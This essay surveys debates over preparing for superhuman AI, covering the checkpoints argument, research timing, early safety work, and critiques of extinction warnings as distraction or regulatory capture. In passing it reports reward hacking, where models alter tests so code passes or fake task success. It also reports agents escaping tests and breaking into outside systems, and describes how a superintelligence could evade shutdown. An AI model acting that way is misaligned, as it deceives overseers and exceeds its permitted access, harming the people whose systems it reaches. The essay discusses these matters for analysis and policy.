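Even if early work could help, it may not be necessary. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," LeCun said in Paris. Pinker gives the same advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer. Swoboda and colleagues combine remarks like these into what they call the checkpoints argument, according to which people could stop at each of several points before a superintelligence could threaten humanity. For the threat to arise, they would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it get hold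 of weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.

Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and so would want to preserve humanity. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if a computer were trying to wipe them out, and would turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk from AI himself, mainly because of people who might misuse it.

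Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a superintelligence at the checkpoints that come after it exists. Such a system could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. If power grids and banks had come to depend on it, switching it off might also do enormous damage. These replies depend on the machine being very capable. One that was only slightly better than the best people might fail at some of these things, which would give people a warning.

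They see more promise in deciding whether to build superhuman machine intelligence at all. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then everyone able to build it would have to hold back. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. An open letter in March 2023 asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months, and no leading company did.

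Having several checkpoints helps less if the same thing can defeat them all. Suppose each of the five has an 80% chance of stopping a dangerous system. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of fierce competition that makes everyone ignore every warning. The chance that all five fail is then a little over 10%, and adding ten more checkpoints of the same kind would hardly change it.

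The checkpoints argument is a good reply to the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, but it gives little reason not to prepare. Stopping at a checkpoint requires tests that reveal dangerous abilities, someone with the authority to act on the results, and a working off switch, all of which take time to develop.

### When to do the work

Some work is better done late. In a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Toby Ord compared working early with working late. He argued that the main reason to wait is that people foresee the near future better than the distant future. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may find that AI was not the greatest danger, that policy mattered more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. The same effort could be much better targeted closer to the time.

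Other kinds of work are more useful if people do them early. A change of direction saves more wasted effort the sooner it happens. Skills and influence last for years, so people who acquire them early can use them for longer. Recruiting others can also multiply effort, and Ord thought an hour spent on it early might well lead to a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research has to happen in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start. He was least sure about this last reason, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years.

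Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work to build up the field or choose its direction could have ten times as much. He therefore recommended focusing mainly on that work for the next decade and doing only as much technical research as it required.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at the same institute, thought this left out an important consideration. Many people will be able to work on a danger that comes late, but only people working now can do anything about one that comes soon. In Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, he compares an extra unit of safety work for AI that comes soon (S), within 20 years, with one for AI that comes later (L), 20 to 70 years away:

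value(S) / value(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S).

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how well people can aim the work today, and *r* is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline. He assumes that the chance of success rises by the same amount each time the total work doubles. The eleventh researcher-year is then worth almost ten times as much as the 101st, which is why *r* is in the denominator.

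Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues for estimates. The median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that people could aim work on the early case 1.5 times as well, and that the later case would get ten times as much work in total. This gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

so an extra unit of work on the less likely case was worth about three times as much. In a second model, where work attracts more work, the ratio was 0.66 and the later case came out ahead. The individual estimates varied enormously. If we combine all the lowest answers in the first model, the ratio is 0.12, and if we combine all the highest, it is 153. Such figures can't determine a budget, but they do show that an early date can deserve a lot of work even if it is unlikely.

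A simple example shows how lead time matters. Suppose SMI has a 25% chance of arriving in 2036 and a 75% chance of arriving in 2056. Preparation takes eight years, so work must begin by 2028 to help if SMI arrives in 2036. A funder can pay for 100 researcher-years, divided between now and the 2040s. Because of nearsightedness, a researcher-year now is worth half as much as one in the 2040s. The work removes a percentage of the risk equal to the square root of the number of effective researcher-years, so returns diminish.

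| Researcher-years now / in the 2040s | Risk removed if SMI arrives in 2036 | Risk removed if it arrives in 2056 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 50 / 50 | 5.0% | 8.7% | 7.7% |
| 20 / 80 | 3.2% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| 0 / 100 | 0% | 10.0% | 7.5% |

Waiting is better than spending everything now, but the best plan is to spend a fifth of the money now. A longer lead time would not always favour starting earlier. If preparation took 12 years, even work begun today would be too late for 2036, and the funder should save everything for the 2040s. If it took two years, work on the early case could wait until 2034, provided the funder could tell by then that SMI might be close.

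The result depends most on how poorly targeted early work is. If a researcher-year now were worth only a tenth of a later one, which was Ord's pessimistic guess, the funder should spend little more than one of the 100 now.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gave a one in five chance that AI powerful enough to transform the world would arrive within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He thinks governments do too little to hedge against an early arrival, but people who already work on AI safety may do too little work whose benefits would take a decade to arrive. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said that people often make the mistake of treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

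### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described a more general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the early 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. When the effects of cars on the air and on cities became clear, millions of people needed a car to get to work.

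AI may already be moving from the first stage to the second. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that AI models went from hardly being able to produce one sensible line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies within four years. A company that now depends on models to write its software would find it much harder to do without them than it would have in 2022. Amodei also says that political institutions move very slowly by comparison.

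Collingridge argued that since forecasts will be wrong, people should make decisions they can easily reverse, keep alternatives available and watch for signs of error. He did not conclude from the dilemma that early control is hopeless, although people sometimes cite it as proof of that. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, for example, could keep enough radiologists to manage without it. People can take precautions like this without knowing how SMI will work. Such precautions would help less if SMI came suddenly, because there might be no period in which the harm was visible and change was still easy.

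### Safety work begun before 2020

Researchers began working on AI safety long before today's models existed, so we can check how well they chose their problems. In 2016 Amodei, then at Google, and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes five ways a cleaning robot might go wrong. It might knock over a vase to take the fastest route. If rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up. It might need more guidance than people had time to give, try something disastrous such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or bring habits from an office to a factory where they were dangerous.

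"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" chose most of its problems well. The cleaning robot that covers up a mess is an example of reward hacking, which developers now see when a model that cannot fix a program changes the tests so that the program passes. The shortage of human guidance has become a large research topic because models produce more work than people can check. Incidents on live websites in 2026 showed that harmful side effects are a real problem too. But the penalties for side effects that researchers developed in the late 2010s, mostly for simple grid-shaped worlds, have played little part in how companies train language models. Dangerous exploration mattered less than the paper suggested, because these models learned first from text rather than by trial and error.

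The clearest success came a year later. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, again including Amodei, wanted to train a program to do things that are easy to recognise but hard to define. They showed people pairs of video clips, a second or two long, and asked which was better. From the answers, they trained a second network, the reward model, to give each clip a score *R*, using the formula

probability that a person prefers A to B = e^*R*(A) / (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B)).

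For example, if A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The program then practised until it earned high scores. With about 900 such comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had managed to write a good reward by hand.

In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large, and OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT. A method developed partly to make future AI safe had become a standard way to make chatbots follow instructions. Its main weakness is that people can reward only what they can judge. In an early experiment, a robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The weakness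 matters more for SMI, which by definition would do work that people find hard to judge.

Other early work has been much less useful. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a research agenda about idealised agents with precisely stated goals. The questions were how such an agent should reason about mathematical facts it has not yet proved, and how it could trust a more intelligent successor. The work produced some admired mathematics, but today's models have no precisely stated goals, and no leading company uses the results to train them. In 2020 MIRI judged that another line of research, which it had begun in 2017, had largely failed, and it later moved its main effort to policy and public communication.

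Early attempts to build up the field also did well. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord did not know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice. This fits what Ord predicted in 2014, though he is not a neutral judge because he helped build the wider movement.

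This record is good evidence that early work can be useful, but weaker evidence that it was necessary. People remember the successes better than the failures. Researchers had tried learning from preferences before 2017, and companies that wanted to sell chatbots would probably have developed the method anyway, perhaps a few years later. The work that carried over mostly used existing learning systems, while MIRI reasoned about a kind of machine that nobody had built, so the record supports LeCun on this point.

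### Whether early warnings backfired

Attention can also do harm. DeepMind's founders met one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, through a 2010 conference on superintelligence organised by what is now MIRI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk and Altman then founded OpenAI partly because they feared what would happen if Google built superhuman machine intelligence first. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, largely because they were worried about safety. People who were warning about AI therefore helped to start or find funding for three of the companies now racing to build the most capable systems.

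Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, since he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this, but he was in a good position to know why OpenAI began.

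The warnings' effect on the date of SMI is much harder to judge. Cheap graphics chips, the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 and Google's 2017 invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, would probably all have come about without the warnings. But OpenAI bet on very large language models earlier than its rivals did, so the warnings may have brought those models forward by some years.

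A 2023 editorial in *Nature* raised a different objection, that talk of doomsday encourages investment in AI and a race between countries. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion, and they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about doomsday. That explanation works well for 2023, but it does not cover the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, when far fewer people cared about the subject and a few of them could make a large difference.

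Amodei accepts part of the criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that a leading company can get its rivals to copy its safety practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. An outsider can't check this, because nobody knows what the other companies would have done without Anthropic.

Some kinds of attention are more likely to backfire than others, which is a reason to choose among them carefully. Telling ambitious people that a machine could rule the world may encourage them to build it. A safety technique that also improves products, as learning from human preferences did, can speed up the whole industry. Studying how to detect dangerous abilities carries much less of either risk.

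### Altman's proposals in 2026

In his second post of 2015, Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario". Dario Amodei, the person he meant, published his own outline for AI legislation eleven years later. By then, governments and companies had taken up some of Altman's five proposals.

Altman thought that regulating SMI would require a new agency. Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that a White House task force on AI, chaired by the director of national intelligence, formally adopted its charter in October. So far it has worked through voluntary agreements with companies, so it is far from the regulator Altman had in mind.

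**Observing progress.** Altman wanted companies to show regulators regularly what their systems could do, without having to disclose their methods. Nonprofit evaluators now do some of this work, with closer access than he suggested. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR and three other organisations, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But Altman also wanted governments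 to look for groups developing SMI unannounced, which evaluators invited by a company can't do.

**Safeguards during development.** His examples were computers with no connection to the outside world, human approval for each round of self-improvement, and outside reviews of the code. The closest thing to outside review is an agreement between the White House and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House describes these controls as a way to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The promises are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House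 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Companies have mostly connected their systems to the internet, since an agent without access is much less useful to customers. Human approval for self-improvement is still only a proposal. Amodei's November plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators by law, and would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explained that going slower is meant to give work on preventing risks time to keep up. Ninety days is long enough to test a model thoroughly, but research that takes years could be finished in that time only if most of it had already been done.

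Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but even his limited plan has won little support. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, though this may change when Democrats take over Congress in January.

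Altman wanted the first SMI to have built-in rules that it do no harm to humanity, detect any other SMI under development, and otherwise have no effect on the world. He admitted that nobody knew how to build in such rules, which is still true. Companies publish descriptions of how their models should behave and train the models to follow them, but they can't guarantee that the models will. The UK AI Security Institute found this when a model attacked a project it could describe as a harmful target. A company would also have little reason to build a machine that had no effect on the world.

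Altman wanted governments to fund groups that followed the rules, and to give priority to safety research. Governments, charities and the AI companies themselves do fund safety research, but there are hardly any binding rules, so funding cannot yet reward groups for following them.

He wrote in 2015 that people didn't have to work out a long-term plan for living with SMI yet, and nobody has. The nearest development Amodei mentions is that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This might help in an emergency, but it doesn't settle what people would do in a world with SMI.

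People have made the most progress on proposals that don't depend on how SMI works. They can observe, audit and report on a system without solving the problem of control, just as officials could investigate air crashes before anyone had built a jet. There has been far less progress on the rules for the first SMI, which needed a technical solution.

Most of these measures date from the autumn of 2026, and a sceptic could say that governments and companies act only when a danger seems close, whatever anyone proposed a decade earlier. But they could bring in evaluators that autumn only because evaluators already existed. METR began in 2022 as a project within another nonprofit, and it needed several years to develop its tests and train its staff.

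### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agree that people should prepare for AI, but not for superintelligence in particular. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and organisations then change how they work, which takes longest. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, which would give people time to notice and correct problems.

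They would therefore put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords. An email provider can do more to prevent the theft because it can check the link and the sender's address. Similarly, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen their orders for dangerous viruses, whether a person or a machine designed them. Such defences would be useful even if SMI never arrived.

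Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies. They argue that such policies would concentrate power and leave everyone else without defences if a model leaked. They also think people can control advanced AI with familiar methods, such as giving a system no more access than its task requires and monitoring what it does.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies, partly because many people use it at work without waiting for their employers to reorganise anything, which is easier than it was for a factory owner to install an electric motor.

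AI can also do harm before customers adopt it, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories gives no protection against what happens inside an AI company. But the incident also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because better access controls and better-defended computers are the kind of precaution they recommend.

Resilience may be enough against a machine that makes mistakes, or against criminals who use one, but it is less reassuring against SMI with goals of its own, which could study the defences and look for a way round them. The two sides are closer on policy than on forecasts. In a joint article in late 2025, members of both sides agreed that AI far more capable than today's would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it soon, and that transparency and auditing were worthwhile in any case.

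Resilience also takes time to build. Replacing insecure software in hospitals and power stations takes years, and so does building factories that can produce a new vaccine quickly. A government that accepted everything Narayanan and Kapoor say would still have to begin some of this work before knowing whether it was needed.

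## Whether the warnings crowd out present harms or serve AI companies

Many people who study the harm AI does today, such as biased decisions, surveillance and misinformation, think that talk of extinction takes money and time from these more urgent problems. Others think the talk mainly helps the companies that build AI, because it makes their products sound powerful or wins them favourable rules. Both objections matter even if SMI is possible, close and dangerous. If the first is right, the subject may already get too much attention, and if the second is right, people should be wary of much of what they hear about it.

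### The distraction argument

The argument became common in 2023. That May, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, called the warnings a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts there will be an intelligence explosion, added in a 2024 blog post that politicians also use the subject to distract from their failure to deal with present problems.

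Swoboda and colleagues turned these complaints into an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to aim legislation at future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today.

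Conclusion: the talk distracts from real harms that AI causes today.

Both premises are empirical. The first makes four claims about cause and effect. The second, though it looks more like a matter of logic, assumes that attention to one danger of AI comes at the expense of attention to another. Attention to one danger could instead displace attention to something unrelated to AI, and a person who starts to worry about extinction might go on to read about biased hiring software.

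Drawing attention away from present harms is a loss only if they deserve it more, so the critics also need to show that they do. News of a pandemic draws attention away from road accidents, and most people think it should. Which danger deserves more attention depends on how large each one is. Two people could agree on how much attention had moved but disagree about whether that was a mistake, if one put the chance of extinction at 10% and the other at zero.

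Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the first premise. They attribute the boom in investment to ChatGPT and point out that executives are prominent in policy debates about many industries, and that tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down. They also found little sign that AI companies steer discussion towards the distant future. When Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills that year on current problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

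These examples show that present harms still get attention, but not that they get as much as they would have without the warnings. Nobody knows what California's legislators would have done with the time they spent on the vetoed bill. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might reduce discrimination without making extinction less likely. One of these researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training, so the paper does not come from a neutral source either.

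### An experiment with headlines

The best evidence about the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

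One group of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across the three subjects.

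Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, and in February the question was how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how serious it would be, so in May they asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

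The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If such headlines distract people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how the existential headlines changed those ratings:

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18 (*p* = 0.00) | – | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
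| Capability, scale of 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (*p* = 0.56) |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

A *p*-value is the probability of getting a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, about three would fall below 0.05 by chance, so the values in the table are corrected for the number of tests.

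Only the May result for impact supports the distraction argument. That result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June study did not reproduce it. But half the people in the May study were British and everyone in the June study was American, so the existential headlines might still have had this effect in Britain.

The June figures for impact are also compatible with a small effect, anywhere from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale. A single set of headlines is therefore very unlikely to have reduced Americans' concern by much, but it could have reduced it slightly.

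In June, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Human extinction would be far worse than biased decisions or lost jobs, so the ratings suggest that many people didn't take the question literally.

The paper's title claims more than the experiments can establish. Answering questions about bias and job losses reminds people of those harms, which reading a front page about extinction does not. People can also rate two dangers nine out of ten each without choosing between them, but an editor can lead with only one story and a legislator can attend only one hearing at a time. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present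 problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, likewise concludes that the finding is evidence against the warnings simply distracting individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Grants, laws and news coverage

The evidence about money is thinner, and much of it dates from 2023. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found that Google search interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady as concern about extinction spread, and that organisations working on present harms were still getting grants. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for the research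 institute that Gebru founded rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

These organisations did not lose their funding, at least at first. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have begun before the warnings became prominent. ChatGPT also made AI-related subjects more popular, and the grants might have grown even faster without the warnings about extinction.

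Both sides of the argument about government attention cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues point out that it dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine, objects that it placed its strongest obligations on the developers of very large models, including future ones. Both descriptions are accurate, because the order gave present harms a good deal of space but set stricter rules for future systems. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

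The international summit on AI safety that Britain held in November 2023 is a clearer case of future risks taking ministers' time from present harms, even if, as the organisers said, other national and international bodies were better placed to handle those harms. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with matters related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness.

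*Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in March 2026, described how the public had moved on from the warnings of 2023. That shift allows a rough test of whether the warnings were the main obstacle to action on present harms. If they were, action should have become easier as they faded. In April 2025 Congress passed a law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But the next month the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate later removed that ban by 99 votes to 1. The greatest threat to state rules on bias and deepfakes that year came from people who wanted less regulation of AI in general.

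Talk of extinction returned suddenly in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher's resignation set off what Axios called an online panic (*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) objected that America's public interest regulators no longer function, and that the press was overlooking this deadlier problem. But people who fear SMI have as much reason as Bode to want working regulators, since an agency too weak to police biased software could hardly police a superhuman machine.

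The LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi as proof that the distraction claim is false. That goes too far, because people who support the same remedy can still compete for the same grant or hearing. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that worry about extinction has driven out concern for present harms, but it does not show how much time or money has moved from one to the other.

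### Alignment and ordinary security

*AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) describes a more specific distraction, within the AI companies. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent built by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's health records.

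Korman thinks that people who fear extinction make such failures more likely. He says they imagine a machine intelligent enough to get past any security control, so security seems pointless and they put their hopes in alignment, which means giving the machine the right goals. He quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that in the long run the only recourse is to make AI systems not want to do bad things.

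Reasoning this way about today's systems would be a serious mistake. Even SMI might be unable to defeat every lock, and the agents that companies run now are much weaker than that. But Korman's example doesn't show that alignment research caused the breach or the delay. A company rushing to release products could neglect security for commercial reasons. Many people who worry about SMI also want better security, because a system that can't reach the internet has fewer ways to do harm, whatever its goals.

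### Which messages move people

A test of campaign messages gives some idea of how the two subjects compete for the public's energy. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from the 18. This format kept people from rating every message highly, as participants in the Zurich experiments could.

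In the survey, messages about jobs did best and messages about children also did well, while existential risk got the lowest score overall. People aged 18 to 24 were more receptive to it than most groups, but even among them it came fourth of the six. If extinction is such a weak reason to sign a petition or contact a politician, it probably hasn't drawn many campaigners away from campaigning about jobs or children. But the survey recorded which messages people found compelling, not what they did afterwards, and it took place almost a year before the panic of September 2026.

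Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy groups and believe that AI could cause extinction. They recommend talking about jobs and children because this could create public demand for rules that would also reduce the risk of extinction. Under their plan, people worried about the future would bring more publicity to present harms. Those who already campaign on these harms might welcome the help, though they could reasonably worry that their new allies would lose interest after getting the rules they wanted.

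### Danger as advertising

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the warnings are also good for business. If a company is building humanity's last invention, investors may stop asking when it will make a profit. Executives who say they alone understand the danger can present themselves as indispensable and avoid democratic oversight. O'Sullivan also argues that the subject shifts responsibility, because people debating what a future machine might do are not asking who set the pace of work in an Amazon warehouse, or why Musk's AI company is polluting the air of a mostly Black neighbourhood in Memphis.

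The science writer Philip Ball makes a related complaint about journalism in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026). He says that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that reporters assume the people who make AI must know best what it will do. This criticism is fair, because knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on pandemics, war or how governments respond to emergencies, and any account of human extinction depends on those subjects too.

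In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who catalogued the errors of early language models, says there is good reason to think that people at some AI companies really believe their warnings. But he thinks a decade of these warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists invest billions more each time someone says that AI will kill everyone.

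Marcus grants that the warnings are sincere, so evidence of sincerity does not answer him. He needs evidence that the warnings brought in the money, and the timing does not fit well. Investors valued OpenAI at about $29 billion in early 2023 and $500 billion in October 2025. Over that period, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, the public largely stopped talking about extinction. Growing sales and better models explain the growth more simply. The warnings may still have mattered in the early years, when OpenAI had no product and needed idealistic staff and donors.

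Warnings can also increase the blame that companies face, so an executive who says that a product may kill its customers is taking a risk that few advertisers would take. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, for example, uses such warnings to ask why governments allow private companies so much power over the future.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules that are supposed to restrain an industry come to serve the companies in it. Safety rules can have this effect without any corruption. Suppose each new model needs an audit costing $10 million. That is 0.1% of annual sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, but half of annual sales for a start-up that sells $20 million. The larger company might support the audit for the sake of safety and still gain from having fewer rivals.

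People with very different politics make this charge about AI. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. On the left, Noah, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), calls it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Axios reported in December that when Amodei set out his plan for legislation in November, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called it "regulatory capture".

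Amodei's plan only partly fits the charge. It covers companies at the frontier, so it would burden a small start-up less than the audit in the example. It would also make a company wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one, which would restrict the leaders most. But if every leading company has to wait, the one in front has less reason to fear that another will overtake it. A company about to reach the frontier would also face costs that the leaders could more easily afford.

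According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks told the two companies to slow down on their own, without asking for anything in return, and would rather rely on product liability than on official approval. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that the fears were "becoming a panic".

Product liability makes a company pay for damage that its products cause. It could work well for ordinary accidents, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a product has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion. A company worth $500 billion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, which gives it far too little reason to be careful. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Asking companies to slow down voluntarily would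 not solve the problem either, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind the others.

The fear that AI companies will capture regulation is therefore a better reason to change who writes the rules than to have no rules. Marcus thinks the warnings have strengthened the companies, but he also wants more regulation. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus considers self-regulation insufficient. To write rules that don't favour the companies, legislators need technical advice from people the companies don't pay, and training those people is one way of giving the subject attention.

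### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Alexander called all these stories of a corporate plot clearly false. He argued that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly stupid.

His first argument relies partly on the worry that AI researchers expressed in the 2024 AI Impacts survey. Most of those surveyed were academics, so the worry extends well beyond people who sell AI. But showing that academics are "just as worried" as company staff would require a similar survey of those staff. Academics may also have their own reasons to be interested in the danger. O'Sullivan argues that charities funding AI safety have influenced what researchers study, and that young researchers choose work that offers money and prestige.

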